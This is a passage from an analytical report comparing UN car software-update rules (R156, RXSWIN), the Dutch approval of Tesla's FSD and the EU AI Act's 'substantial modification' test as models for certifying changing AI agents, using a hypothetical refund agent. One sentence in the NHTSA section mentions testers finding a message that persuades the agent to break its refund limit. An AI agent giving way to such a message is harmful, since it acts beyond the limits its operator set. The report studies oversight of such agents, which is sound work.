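R156 defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, "including a change of the configuration parameters" (paragraph 2.3). A maker that leaves every line of code alone and changes one stored number has therefore made an update. For each one, the maker's procedures have to cover these steps:

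1. Identify the cars that will receive the update, and check that it is compatible with their last known hardware and software (7.1.1.6 and 7.1.1.7).
2. Find any other systems that depend on the one being changed (7.1.1.5).
3. Assess whether the update affects a type-approved system, including any parameter that the authority used to define or approve that system (7.1.1.8).
4. Assess whether the update adds, alters or enables functions that were absent or switched off at approval, or changes anything else that legislation defines (7.1.1.9).
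5. Record the results, including whether the maker sought approval for the update (7.1.2.5).

For the fourth step, paragraph 7.1.1.9 requires the maker to consider whether entries in the approval file will need to change, whether existing test results no longer cover the modified vehicle, and whether changed functions will affect the approval. Any of these is a sign that the old approval may no longer be enough.

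These signs overlap, but each can reveal a change that the others miss. A maker might replace one approved steering program with another that behaves identically, which changes the file but leaves the measurements valid. It might adjust a value that isn't in the file and still invalidate a measurement. Or it might switch on a dormant function, such as automatic lane changing, that has no old test results to invalidate.

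If an update shows none of these signs, the maker records its reasoning and releases the update without notifying anyone. Otherwise, the maker submits the update to the authority. Each UN regulation has its own clause for such changes. The clause in R156, which covers changes to the update arrangements themselves, is typical. Under it, the authority may accept that the modified design still complies with the existing approval or require a further test report (paragraph 8.1). The authority then confirms, extends or refuses the approval.

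An extension amends the existing approval to cover the changed design. A new approval is necessary when the change creates a different vehicle type, which each regulation defines for itself. Under R156, vehicles are of different types if they differ in the manufacturer's name for the type or in the essential design of their update processes (2.1). A car could therefore need a new steering approval while its R156 approval is unchanged.

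Makers can track the software relevant to a car's approval with an RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of a regulation, so R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to a car's steering approval under Regulation No 79. The maker must change the RXSWIN when a modification leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval (paragraph 7.2.1.2.1). Smaller changes don't require a new RXSWIN, so several versions of the software may share one. A register lists the exact versions covered by each RXSWIN, with checksums or similar data for detecting alterations (7.1.2.3).

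Outsiders can read the RXSWIN through the car's standard diagnostic port. Under the original R156, a maker that did not store RXSWINs on the car had to declare the car's software versions to the authority and update the declaration with every new version (7.2.1.2.2).

### A steering update and an entertainment update

Suppose a carmaker prepares two updates for the same car. One changes a single stored value so that the lane-keeping system steers back towards the centre of the lane earlier and harder. The other adds a music app and rearranges the entertainment menus.

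| | Lane-keeping update | Entertainment update |
|---|---|---|
| Approved system affected | Steering, under Regulation No 79 | None |
| Approval file | The recorded steering value changes | No entry changes |
| Test results | They describe the old steering behaviour | They still describe the car |
| Functions | Lane-keeping behaves differently | No approved function changes |
| Maker's decision | Notify the authority | Record the assessment and release |
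| R79SWIN | 0023 becomes 0024 | Stays at 0023 |

Zastrow works through the paperwork for a steering update of this kind. The original approval certificate is number 00322, extension 00, and its information document lists R79SWIN 0023. The maker submits a new information document with R79SWIN 0024, and the authority issues extension 01 to the same certificate. The maker then informs the approval authorities that the new software is authorised for cars already on the road, after which owners can install it. At a periodic inspection, an inspector can read the R79SWIN from the car and check whether its software is authorised.

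The entertainment update needs no extension, but R156 still requires the maker to document its purpose, the systems it may affect and how it passed verification, as for every update. The check on dependencies could change the outcome if the new menus can cover the lane-keeping warnings on a shared screen, because the update would then affect an approved system even though the steering software hasn't changed.

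A steering update can also be minor, because R156 classifies updates by their effects, not by the component edited. If the engineers reorganise the lane-keeping code and tests show that the car steers exactly as before, the R79SWIN can stay at 0023, and the maker adds the new version to the register.

### Who checks the maker's judgement?

The maker decides whether an update needs the authority's attention. This is the most important decision in the process, and leaving it to the maker is an obvious weakness. Notifying the authority takes time and may require new tests, so a maker under pressure to release an update has a reason to conclude that it changes nothing important. Nobody outside the company has to see that conclusion before the update reaches drivers.

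R156 partly addresses this by requiring the authority to check the maker's past decisions periodically, particularly where the maker "chose not to notify" it, though the authority may check a sample rather than every decision (paragraph 9.1.3). The authority may also verify the SUMS at any time and withdraw the certificate if the maker no longer meets the requirements (paragraph 6.7).

R156 doesn't specify a sample size, and a small sample can miss a few bad decisions. Suppose a maker releases 200 updates between two checks without notifying the authority, but should have notified it about four of them. An inspector who reads 20 records at random has about a 35% chance of picking at least one of the four. With 60 records, the chance is about 76%. Even after picking one, the inspector has to recognise the mistake from the maker's own record. Inspectors can improve their chances by starting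 with updates that affected approved systems, which the records have to list. But if the maker overlooked an update's effect on the steering, that effect will be missing from the list too.

The best argument for the arrangement is that an authority reviewing every update would need far more staff, and drivers would wait longer for security fixes. The maker also has the source code, the test equipment and the engineers who understand the change. It also risks losing its SUMS certificate, without which it cannot get new vehicle types approved under R156. A large maker would therefore be unwise to conceal a steering change if the authority had a reasonable chance of finding out. However, an authority may hesitate to impose such a severe penalty, especially on a major employer.

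Letting the maker judge its own updates seems easiest to defend when the decision is nearly mechanical, such as when an update changes a value that appears in the approval file. It is harder to defend when the maker has to predict how a change will affect another part of the car.

Splitting responsibility between authorities can weaken the checks further. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects and summarises the UN's papers on vehicle rules, lists a March 2026 proposal in which Germany asked for a single authority to issue both the management-system certificate and the type approval. Germany reported a case where different authorities had issued the two, which made assessment and enforcement harder. The UK replied that requiring a single authority would have major consequences for makers that use several, and suggested better information sharing for the time being.

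By May 2026 the UK had joined France, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in proposing a new paragraph that would bar an authority from approving a vehicle under R156 if another authority had issued the SUMS certificate (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155 and R156*, 2026). The working group was still reviewing proposals on this subject in September 2026.

### What the UN adopted in 2025

In November 2025 the World Forum adopted the 01 series of amendments to R156, the regulation's first major revision, by 42 votes to none. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025) describes the amendments' aim as introducing requirements for using RXSWIN. The World Forum also voted unanimously to change the general provisions on RXSWIN in its Consolidated Resolution on the Construction of Vehicles, which contains shared definitions that individual regulations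 can refer to.

After a vote on an amendment, the UN notifies the participating countries, and the amendment takes effect unless enough of them object within six months, according to the European Commission. A seat-belt amendment from the same session took effect on 4 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so the 01 series probably took effect at about the same time.

The meaning of the new text was still under discussion in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a paper on when the text requires an RXSWIN. Under the paper's interpretation, a maker that updates registered cars needs an RXSWIN for every approval it assesses during the update process, except for systems it does not plan to update. The paper also proposes deleting the duty to declare each new software version, on the grounds that makers would already declare versions under the individual regulations.

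### Disputes that are still open

R156 can require an R79SWIN, but the steering approval is issued under Regulation No 79, so that regulation's forms need a place for the number. France has therefore proposed adding software provisions to the individual regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) covers thirteen of them, including those for steering, emergency braking and driver assistance. In September 2026 the responsible working party asked for a set of changes to this proposal to be resubmitted as an official paper at its next session, so the amendments have not been adopted.

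Car makers, through their association OICA, have objected to putting RXSWIN provisions into every regulation. In February 2026, OICA doubted that this would add much and warned of circular references between those regulations and R156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). In September it added that the World Forum's request would mean amending more than 100 regulations. France replied that all the working parties had a mandate to do this, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 51, 64, 138, 141, 142* (2026).

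The circularity looks like a drafting problem, since the regulations can all take their definition from the Consolidated Resolution. The workload seems more serious, because only some approvals will have a standard way to identify their software until the working parties finish.

Type approval was developed to control what carmakers sell, and it works less well for a registered car that changes years after its sale. By then the steering rules may be stricter, or the factory may be fitting different hardware to new cars of the same type. The French proposal would let a carmaker obtain separate approvals for the software on registered cars and on new ones, without repeating tests where possible.

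The French proposal would also change what happens when production ends. Under paragraph 11.1 of R156, a maker that stops building a type must inform the authority, which then notifies other countries. But owners may drive those cars for many more years, and they will still need updates. The proposal would not count production as definitively discontinued if the maker intended to obtain further extensions for cars on the road. In 2021 Zastrow had listed updates to registered cars as an open point, partly because national registration laws also have to permit them.

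A supplier can get some parts, such as headlamps, approved independently of any car. The third unsettled matter is whether such a part needs its own RXSWIN if it contains software. A May 2026 status report on GlobalAutoRegs lists this question as still pending, along with how to number approvals after a software update. The working group has set up a smaller group on component approval, mainly for R155, the companion regulation on cybersecurity.

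### Which parts of the system would work for agents?

R156's definition of a software update would transfer easily to AI agents. It would cover the retailer raising the refund agent's step budget, even though that changes one number and no code. It would also cover a higher refund limit or a reworded system prompt. An agent developer could keep the same records as a car maker, including the reasons for treating a change as harmless, and let an assessor inspect a sample.

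The three signs are useful for agents too. The new bank-transfer tool changes the agent's approval file and adds a function. The larger step budget doesn't change the tools, but it puts the January results in doubt because they came from an agent that had to stop after twenty steps. The reworded prompt also puts those results in doubt, given how much rewording mattered in Gringras's experiments.

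R156 saves work because makers can release many updates without involving the authority. A car's entertainment software and its steering are largely separate, and engineers can check the few connections between them. In an agent, however, the model reads the system prompt, the tool definitions and the conversation together, so a change to any of them may affect every decision. In TopoBench, simply adding two tools made a model worse at solving puzzles. If almost every change to an agent shows one of the three signs, the developer will have to notify the assessor almost every time, and the system will lose much of its advantage.

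An equivalent of RXSWIN would be only partly reliable. The software firm could give the approved configuration a number and keep checksums of its prompt, control loop and tool definitions. But R156 requires a car maker to be able to verify that the software on a component matches the versions registered under its RXSWIN (paragraph 7.1.1.4). The software firm cannot do this for the weights, which are on the model provider's servers, or for the tracking tool, which belongs to the courier. Since tools can change without a new version number, as in ProbeID, the firm's number could stay the same after the agent had changed.

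R156 fits changes to memory even less well. It relies on somebody preparing a package and sending it to the car, which gives the maker a chance to assess the change first. The refund team's shared memory changes whenever an agent writes to it, with no package or release at which to assess the change.

Coding agents also change much faster than cars. At the rates Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured, an agent would have about 230 to 2,800 releases during a three-year certificate. An assessor could still check a sample of the decisions, but many faulty releases would be out of use before anyone examined them.

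Car regulation also depends on stable requirements. Regulation No 79 applies the same steering rules to every maker, and a change takes effect only after countries vote for it and a notice period passes. A maker can therefore compare an update with a known list of parameters. The refund agent has to follow a returns policy that the retailer can rewrite in an afternoon, and no one has an agreed list of the parameters that determine whether an agent will follow it.

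The steering rules also include physical test procedures. A test driver can take a car round a marked bend at a set speed, measure its path, and repeat the test after an update. Engineers can also use physics to estimate how a stronger steering correction will behave at other speeds. An agent's test results vary from run to run and depend on how much effort the testers put in, and no comparable theory predicts what a new sentence in the prompt will do. The contrast is smaller for driving software built on neural networks, such as Tesla's, because engineers cannot work out its behaviour from a list of parameters either.

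## What happened when Tesla's supervised driving software was type-approved?

Of the products that have gone through type approval, Tesla's driving software is probably the closest to an AI agent. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses a neural network to steer, accelerate and brake on city streets and motorways while a driver watches. Tesla changes it through over-the-air updates. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in the EU to approve it.

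### An exemption from the existing rules

UN Regulation No 171, or R171, covers systems that steer a car and control its speed while the driver remains responsible. It requires measures against overreliance, such as visual and audible warnings, and makers must report on performance at least once a year, according to Electrek (2026). The rules already allowed approval of systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but not on other roads, where FSD also allows it.

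According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026), Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation lets an authority approve a new technology that conflicts with existing requirements if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as those requirements demand. The approval is provisional and at first covers only the authority's own country, though other member states may recognise it. EU-wide approval needs the European Commission's authorisation, after a vote by member states. The Commission must then adapt the general rules, which Traficom expects to take about two years. After that, every maker can use the technology.

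Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's published case for FSD, lists five exemption requests. Two would let FSD start manoeuvres by itself and omit reminders to hold the wheel, one on highways and one elsewhere. The other three would let it start manoeuvres regardless of the driver's detected state, corner harder than R171 allows, and exceed the detected speed limit to match traffic.

Tesla argues that its network chooses a path by "continuous probabilistic optimization" and so does not fit regulations written for deterministic systems. Traficom also attributes some of the exemptions to the fact that FSD works as a single system, while the rules assume separate functions. An assessor would have the same difficulty testing the refund agent's judgement of fraud separately from its reading of the returns policy.

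### What RDW tested

RDW assessed FSD for more than 18 months. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June 2026, it carried out more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres that cars with FSD had driven in Europe, and compared data from FSD test cars with data from recent Teslas without FSD. RDW checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

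RDW has described these tests but not published their results, so the most detailed public evidence comes from Tesla. The company reports that in North America, Teslas using FSD have 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on road type, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla concedes that it could not control for weather, traffic density or time of day. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, and may do so on easier trips.

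There is less evidence from Europe. Tesla's engineering cars drove over 793,000 miles (about 1.3 million kilometres) in eight countries without a collision that the company attributed to FSD. In six cities, FSD passed more than 99% of 230,000 scenario tests. It passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, which leaves about 77 failures, although Tesla counted no safety-critical events. Engineering drivers could intervene, so the collision record reflects the driver and the software together.

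RDW says that FSD systems in Europe and the United States are not directly comparable because the cars run different software versions with different functions. This weakens Tesla's collision statistics as evidence for the European version. In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW safety figures that independent researchers considered misleading (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to reopen the approval. He said that the disputed claim had played no part in RDW's assessment (ANP, 2026, *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen*).

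RDW's European comparison avoids the problem of different software versions, but it may have compared Tesla's test drivers with ordinary owners. RDW also became more cautious in its conclusion, calling FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April but "at least as safe" in June. Article 39 requires only that a system be at least as safe.

### One public update and many unknown ones

When RDW approved version 2026.3.6, Tesla was already preparing a more advanced one, according to The Next Web (2026). There appears to be no public record of which versions have been released since then, which of them needed an extension or new tests, or how long RDW took to assess them. RDW normally does not comment on manufacturers' applications because the information is market-sensitive.

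The exception is a set of changes that RDW announced on 3 November at Tesla's request, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). Until then, a driver could let FSD exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. The update lowers that maximum to 10%, resets the margin to zero whenever the car starts, and renames the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

RDW concluded that the update would not impair the system or the car's driving and would have no unexpected effects. The existing approval therefore needed no amendment, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). RDW informed the nine other countries that had adopted its approval. In R156's terms, RDW confirmed the approval without extending it.

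The length of the review is not public either. On 6 October, Germany's transport ministry backed EU-wide approval with a 10% cap and said Tesla had offered to change the software's name, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. RDW announced its decision four weeks later, but Tesla may have applied before or after the German statement.

This case was easy because the new speed range lies entirely within the old one, but a restriction can still have side effects. Traficom notes that Tesla had defended the larger margin partly by arguing that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. If the retailer lowered the refund agent's limit from €200 to €100, no single payment made without approval could be larger than before. But employees would have more cases to approve and might check each one less carefully.

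A retrained neural network would be a much harder test of the system, because new weights could change how the car behaves at every junction without changing its listed functions or settings. The most useful thing an assessor of agents could learn from this case is whether RDW repeats its road tests for such a version or relies on Tesla's, but that information is not public.

Emails that Reuters obtained suggest that RDW relied heavily on Tesla's update process. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that when Tesla resisted a meeting about over-the-air (OTA) updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not "question the quality and process for OTA's". Relying on the process could be reasonable if an authority had already audited it, but an audit of how Tesla prepares and records updates cannot show that a retrained network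 still drives as well as the one RDW tested.

The emails also show Tesla bargaining over the review. Tesla disputed a €365,000 invoice for five months of work, and a week later an RDW employee invited the company to suggest ways to reduce RDW's workload. Tesla also wanted RDW to accept the company's own test reports in place of tests witnessed by an inspector, and RDW offered to monitor some tests remotely. None of this proves that RDW lowered its standard. However, an assessor of AI agents would probably face similar pressure, and more often if each new release required another paid review.

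An update can also add the whole system to a car sold without it. Traficom decided that such cars do not normally need a modification inspection, because RDW had already assessed the car with FSD installed and the retrofit follows the international rules on software updates.

### Monitoring on the road

RDW has temporarily increased how often Tesla reports, from once a year to once a month. RDW said that by June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents". On 1 December, NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) reported that no incident had yet required RDW to intervene.

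This is encouraging but limited evidence. In its June statement, RDW did not define a relevant incident or say how much of the distance was driven with FSD on. If a type of incident happened on average once every 8 million kilometres, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 24 million. Fatal crashes are much rarer than that, so the record cannot show whether FSD makes them more or less common.

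RDW has also given no figures for how often drivers had to take over. If drivers were attentive, a system that needed them to intervene every day could have the same incident record as one that never did. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026) reports that the Danish motoring association FDM found a serious error in FSD's behaviour when it did its own assessment.

### The safety council's questions

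Six days after the approval, the road safety campaign group ETSC sent RDW nine questions in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). RDW does not seem to have published a point-by-point reply, but its general statements in April and June partly answer some of the questions.

| ETSC's questions | RDW's statements in April and June |
|---|---|
| What evidence shows a benefit beyond mandatory systems such as automatic emergency braking? | A description of the tests, without results |
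| How does driver monitoring work, and how reliable is it? (two questions) | Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are available; no error rates or reaction times |
| Did RDW test FSD in other EU countries? | Data from 1.8 million km in Europe; no breakdown by country |
| Which version of R171 did RDW apply to the parts that needed no exemption? | Tests followed European regulations; no further detail |
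| How does RDW monitor FSD in use? | Monthly reports and continuous data analysis |
| Did RDW consider US investigations of FSD? | No mention |
| Did RDW test FSD at night? | A wide range of conditions; no mention of night |
| How did RDW assess overreliance after weeks or months of use? | Repeated inattention temporarily disables FSD; no findings on prolonged use |

RDW says it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval. In June, ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026) urged other countries not to recognise the approval until someone other than Tesla had publicly answered a short set of questions.

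Foreign authorities can see more than the public can. Traficom was reviewing the approval documents with RDW and Tesla, and had found a problem that would not show up in the collision figures. In an emergency, a driver has to move both hands to a steering wheel that may already be turning. Traficom wanted to know whether this made the car harder to control than cars with existing systems.

### The vote on EU-wide approval

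By 1 December, the Netherlands and eleven other EU countries had authorised FSD. EU-wide approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states (55%), representing at least 65% of the population. The vote could take place on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

Germany and Italy have said they support approval. GoAuto (2026) reported in June that the Swedish Transport Administration had recommended voting against it unless Tesla removed the option to exceed the speed limit. The November update reduced how far over the limit the car can go but kept the option, so Sweden's objection may stand.

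### Certification by the maker in the United States

American car makers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them once they are in use. Tesla can therefore release an FSD update to American drivers without prior approval. Drivers get improvements and safety fixes sooner, but the regulator may discover a fault only after thousands of cars have it.

The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can still impose lasting requirements. In a 2023 recall of an earlier version, Tesla changed how its cars continued straight ahead from a turning lane and removed one way of setting a speed above the limit. According to the recall document published by NHTSA, the remedy will "carry over to all subsequent software releases" containing the feature. An agent's assessor could impose the same kind of requirement. Once testers find a message that persuades the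 refund agent to break its limit, every later release should have to resist that message.

The agency is now investigating whether FSD detects when glare or another problem impairs its cameras, and whether it breaks traffic laws, such as by running red lights. Europe still needs investigations like these even though it approves systems in advance. ETSC points out in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* that Europe has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent American body that investigates crashes.

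### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Although RDW could not read the neural network's rules, it could approve the network by testing how it drove in particular cars. This is a precedent for certifying agents by their behaviour. But Tesla makes the car, trains the network and distributes the updates, so it can tell RDW exactly what it is changing, whereas parts of the refund agent belong to other companies.

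An 18-month assessment is also far too slow for agents that change every week. RDW's method would work for agents only if most releases could reuse test results from an earlier one, and the public record does not show how much of this reuse RDW allows for FSD.

FSD also has a driver, whose monitoring and intervention Traficom calls the system's "primary means of risk management". The refund agent pays refunds of up to €200 unsupervised, so its certificate has to be based on what the agent does alone. Larger refunds need an employee's approval. That is closer to Tesla's arrangement and in one respect better, because the employee can take several minutes to decide, while a driver may have less than a second.

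## When does EU law treat a changed AI system as a new one?

RDW left Tesla's approval unchanged in November because it concluded that the update would not impair the system. The EU's AI Act, which covers AI systems in many fields, has its own test for such decisions. If a change counts as a "substantial modification", the law treats the result as a new system, and its provider must assess it again. After any other change, the original assessment remains valid.

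### The definition, part by part

Article 3(23) of the Act covers changes to an AI system that is already on the market or in service. Such a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, and if it also either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modifies the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. In short:

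substantial modification = unforeseen and (compliance affected or purpose modified)

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines each part of this test. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members are regulators and companies. Members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes the paper.

The condition about foresight gives providers some control over whether a changed system is treated as new. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that these changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. A provider can therefore pay for a broad first assessment that covers many later changes, or choose a narrow one and leave whoever changes the system later to pay for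 reassessment.

The condition about compliance refers to the Act's requirements on risk management, data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It is hard to apply because "affected" could mean that the system may now fall short of a requirement, or that something relevant to a requirement has changed, even for the better.

Recital 128 of the Act, which explains the rule, supports the broader meaning. It calls for a new assessment after any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. But a recital cannot override an article, and Article 3(23) requires that compliance "is affected". Under that wording, a developer has to test the changed system to find out whether it needs a new assessment, and this testing is much of the work of an assessment.

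Under the Act, a system's purpose is the one its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A vague description leaves more room for later changes, but if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not exclude high-risk uses that the advertising promotes.

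### Which agents the rules reach, and when

The test applies only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need an outside assessment, or is such a product itself. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in the Act's Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education and essential services.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that the AI Act does not define "agent". The duties that apply depend on the field an agent works in, what external actions it takes and whose rights it affects. They class an agent that screens job applications as high-risk. Unless it forms part of credit or insurance decisions, a customer-service agent that processes refunds is normally subject only to transparency duties under the AI Act, along with duties under other laws such as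 data protection. The test for substantial modification would therefore probably never apply to the refund agent.

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's draft says that human involvement cannot change the provider's intended purpose for a system. Some systems listed in Annex III can avoid the high-risk category if the provider demonstrates that they do only narrow or preparatory work.

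Providers do not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For systems in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation did not change the definition of substantial modification or the duty to reassess.

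It did clarify what happens to older systems. A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without further certification until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

For an agent that changes every week, this exemption could end soon after the rules start to apply or last for years, depending on whether a new prompt or tool counts as a change to the design. The exemption also gives providers a reason to leave an old design unchanged, even if it has a weaker model or known faults.

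For Annex III systems other than biometric ones, the provider judges whether its own change is substantial and, if so, assesses the changed system itself. The regulation lists the types of system that outside bodies can apply for authorisation to assess, and biometric systems are the only Annex III systems on the list. The list also has a code for emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI", but does not define the phrase.

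### When a customer becomes the provider

A business that buys an AI system normally has the lighter duties of a deployer. Under Article 25(1), it takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

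The last of these needs no technical change to the underlying system. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and connects it to a template containing a job description and a batch of CVs. The system returns a ranked shortlist. The company has become the provider of a high-risk recruiting system, even though it has not changed the model.

CERRE finds other cases harder. Suppose the company gives the same chat system to all its employees as a general assistant. Personnel staff still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons, although no manager decided to deploy a recruiting system. Agents are harder still, because they may take up a high-risk task on their own while pursuing a broader goal. CERRE considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to that situation because the agent's purpose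 comes from its own behaviour rather than from anyone's decision to use it that way.

When a customer becomes the provider of a system, the original provider loses that role but must help the new one. Under the July regulation, this help can include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one.

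Article 25(4) also requires suppliers of models and tools to have a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system, specifying the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers who offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Since July, breaches of Articles 25(2) and 25(4) have also been on the Act's list of infringements that can lead to fines.

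These duties would give the refund agent's developer a legal basis for asking the courier to announce changes to its tracking tool. But according to CERRE, the Act contains little about how companies should notify one another, and a customer that modifies a system seems to have no direct duty to tell its original provider. The retailer could become the refund agent's provider without the software firm knowing, and perhaps without realising it itself.

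### The older tests for products and software

The idea of a substantial modification comes from EU product law. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a 2022 handbook on that law, treats a modified product as new if three things are true, in CERRE's summary:

1. Someone has modified its original performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
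3. Someone makes the product available or, where relevant, puts it into service.

Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. After a substantial modification, the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects of the product that the modification did not affect.

The AI Act has no exact counterpart to the second condition, which matters when a change makes a system safer. Suppose the software firm adds a check that makes the refund agent refuse payments to cards reported stolen. If the check works, it lowers the risk and creates no new hazard, so the agent would not count as a new product under the Blue Guide. Under the broad reading of Article 3(23), however, the check affects compliance, so the agent needs a new assessment. Recital 128 says that the Act follows the established notion of substantial modification for products, which is a good argument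 for reading "affected" more narrowly and letting providers make safety fixes without a new assessment.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, defines a substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act. On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published non-binding guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act with 67 practical examples, according to its announcement, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

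According to CERRE, the draft of that guidance treats a software update as substantial if it introduces new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. The manufacturer considers whether the update opens new routes for attackers, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. This test is easier to apply than the AI Act's wording because an engineer can compare an update with a written list of risks. But it covers only security, so it could miss a change that makes the refund agent less fair to customers.

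### Guidance on the AI Act

*Article 96* of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. In December 2025 the Commission said its AI Office would develop several sets of guidelines in 2026, as MLex reported in *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*. The May 2026 draft on classification mentions that separate guidelines were being prepared on when a customer becomes a provider. In June CERRE still described the guidance on substantial modification as forthcoming, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

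CERRE proposes that the guidance list changes that do and do not qualify, as EU guidance on medical software does. It also suggests sorting changes into four layers.

| Layer | CERRE's examples | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuning, training on new human feedback, changes to the model's architecture | The model provider retrains the weights |
| System | New tools or data sources, agent scaffolding, revised prompts that unlock new capabilities | The retailer connects a payment tool |
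| Safeguards | Changes to filters, guardrails or safety thresholds | The retailer raises the €200 limit |
| Organisation | Changes to human oversight or to responsibility for monitoring | One employee takes over approvals from three |

Changes in the last layer are easy to overlook because the software stays the same. If the one remaining employee has three times as many refunds to approve, the agent's human oversight is weaker than it was at the assessment, and human oversight is one of the Act's requirements. The layers help a provider find changes that might matter, but not decide which are substantial, because each layer contains both trivial and serious changes.

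### A recruiting system and four smaller changes

CERRE applies the definition to a retailer that buys an AI system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department later uses it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, CERRE considers them likely to be a substantial modification, because the purpose has changed and the new data and features may affect both performance and risk.

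It then describes four smaller changes, each on its own, and the answers become much less certain:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, not just entry-level ones.
- The personnel department retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance between demographic groups.
- The department changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
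- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects how accurately the system predicts.

CERRE says the answer for the model swap depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such an upgrade or the exception for continuous learning covers it. The exception seems a poor fit, because Recital 128 describes systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions, whereas here a company replaces one finished model with another. If the vendor didn't plan for the swap, a significant effect on accuracy seems enough to affect compliance, because accuracy is one of the Act's requirements.

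The amount of engineering behind a change matters little. If the department lowers the cut-off for interviews, it changes who gets one without retraining the model or editing any code. This is a planned change if the vendor assessed the system across the full range of settings it offers. If the vendor tested only the default settings, the department may have become a provider.

CERRE recommends that routine updates normally stay outside the regime, so that fear of a new assessment does not discourage companies from improving their systems. Its corporate members would benefit, but the argument is still reasonable. CERRE also suggests a periodic check on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, a safeguard that would place some burden on those members.

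Such a check could be necessary because small losses add up. Suppose the refund agent settles 97% of test cases correctly and its developer treats any loss of less than half a percentage point as routine. Five updates that each lower its score by 0.45 points would bring it down to 94.75%, below its 95% threshold, although each update would count as routine. A loss of 0.45 points is also too small to detect reliably in most of the agent experiments described earlier. To catch the cumulative loss, the developer would have to compare the latest version with the one it originally assessed, not just with the previous one.

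### When one system's update degrades another

The hardest of CERRE's examples is a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment. System A estimates each patient's risk before an operation. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to decide how sensitive the patient's alarms should be on the ward. System D then uses C's predictions to help allocate beds.

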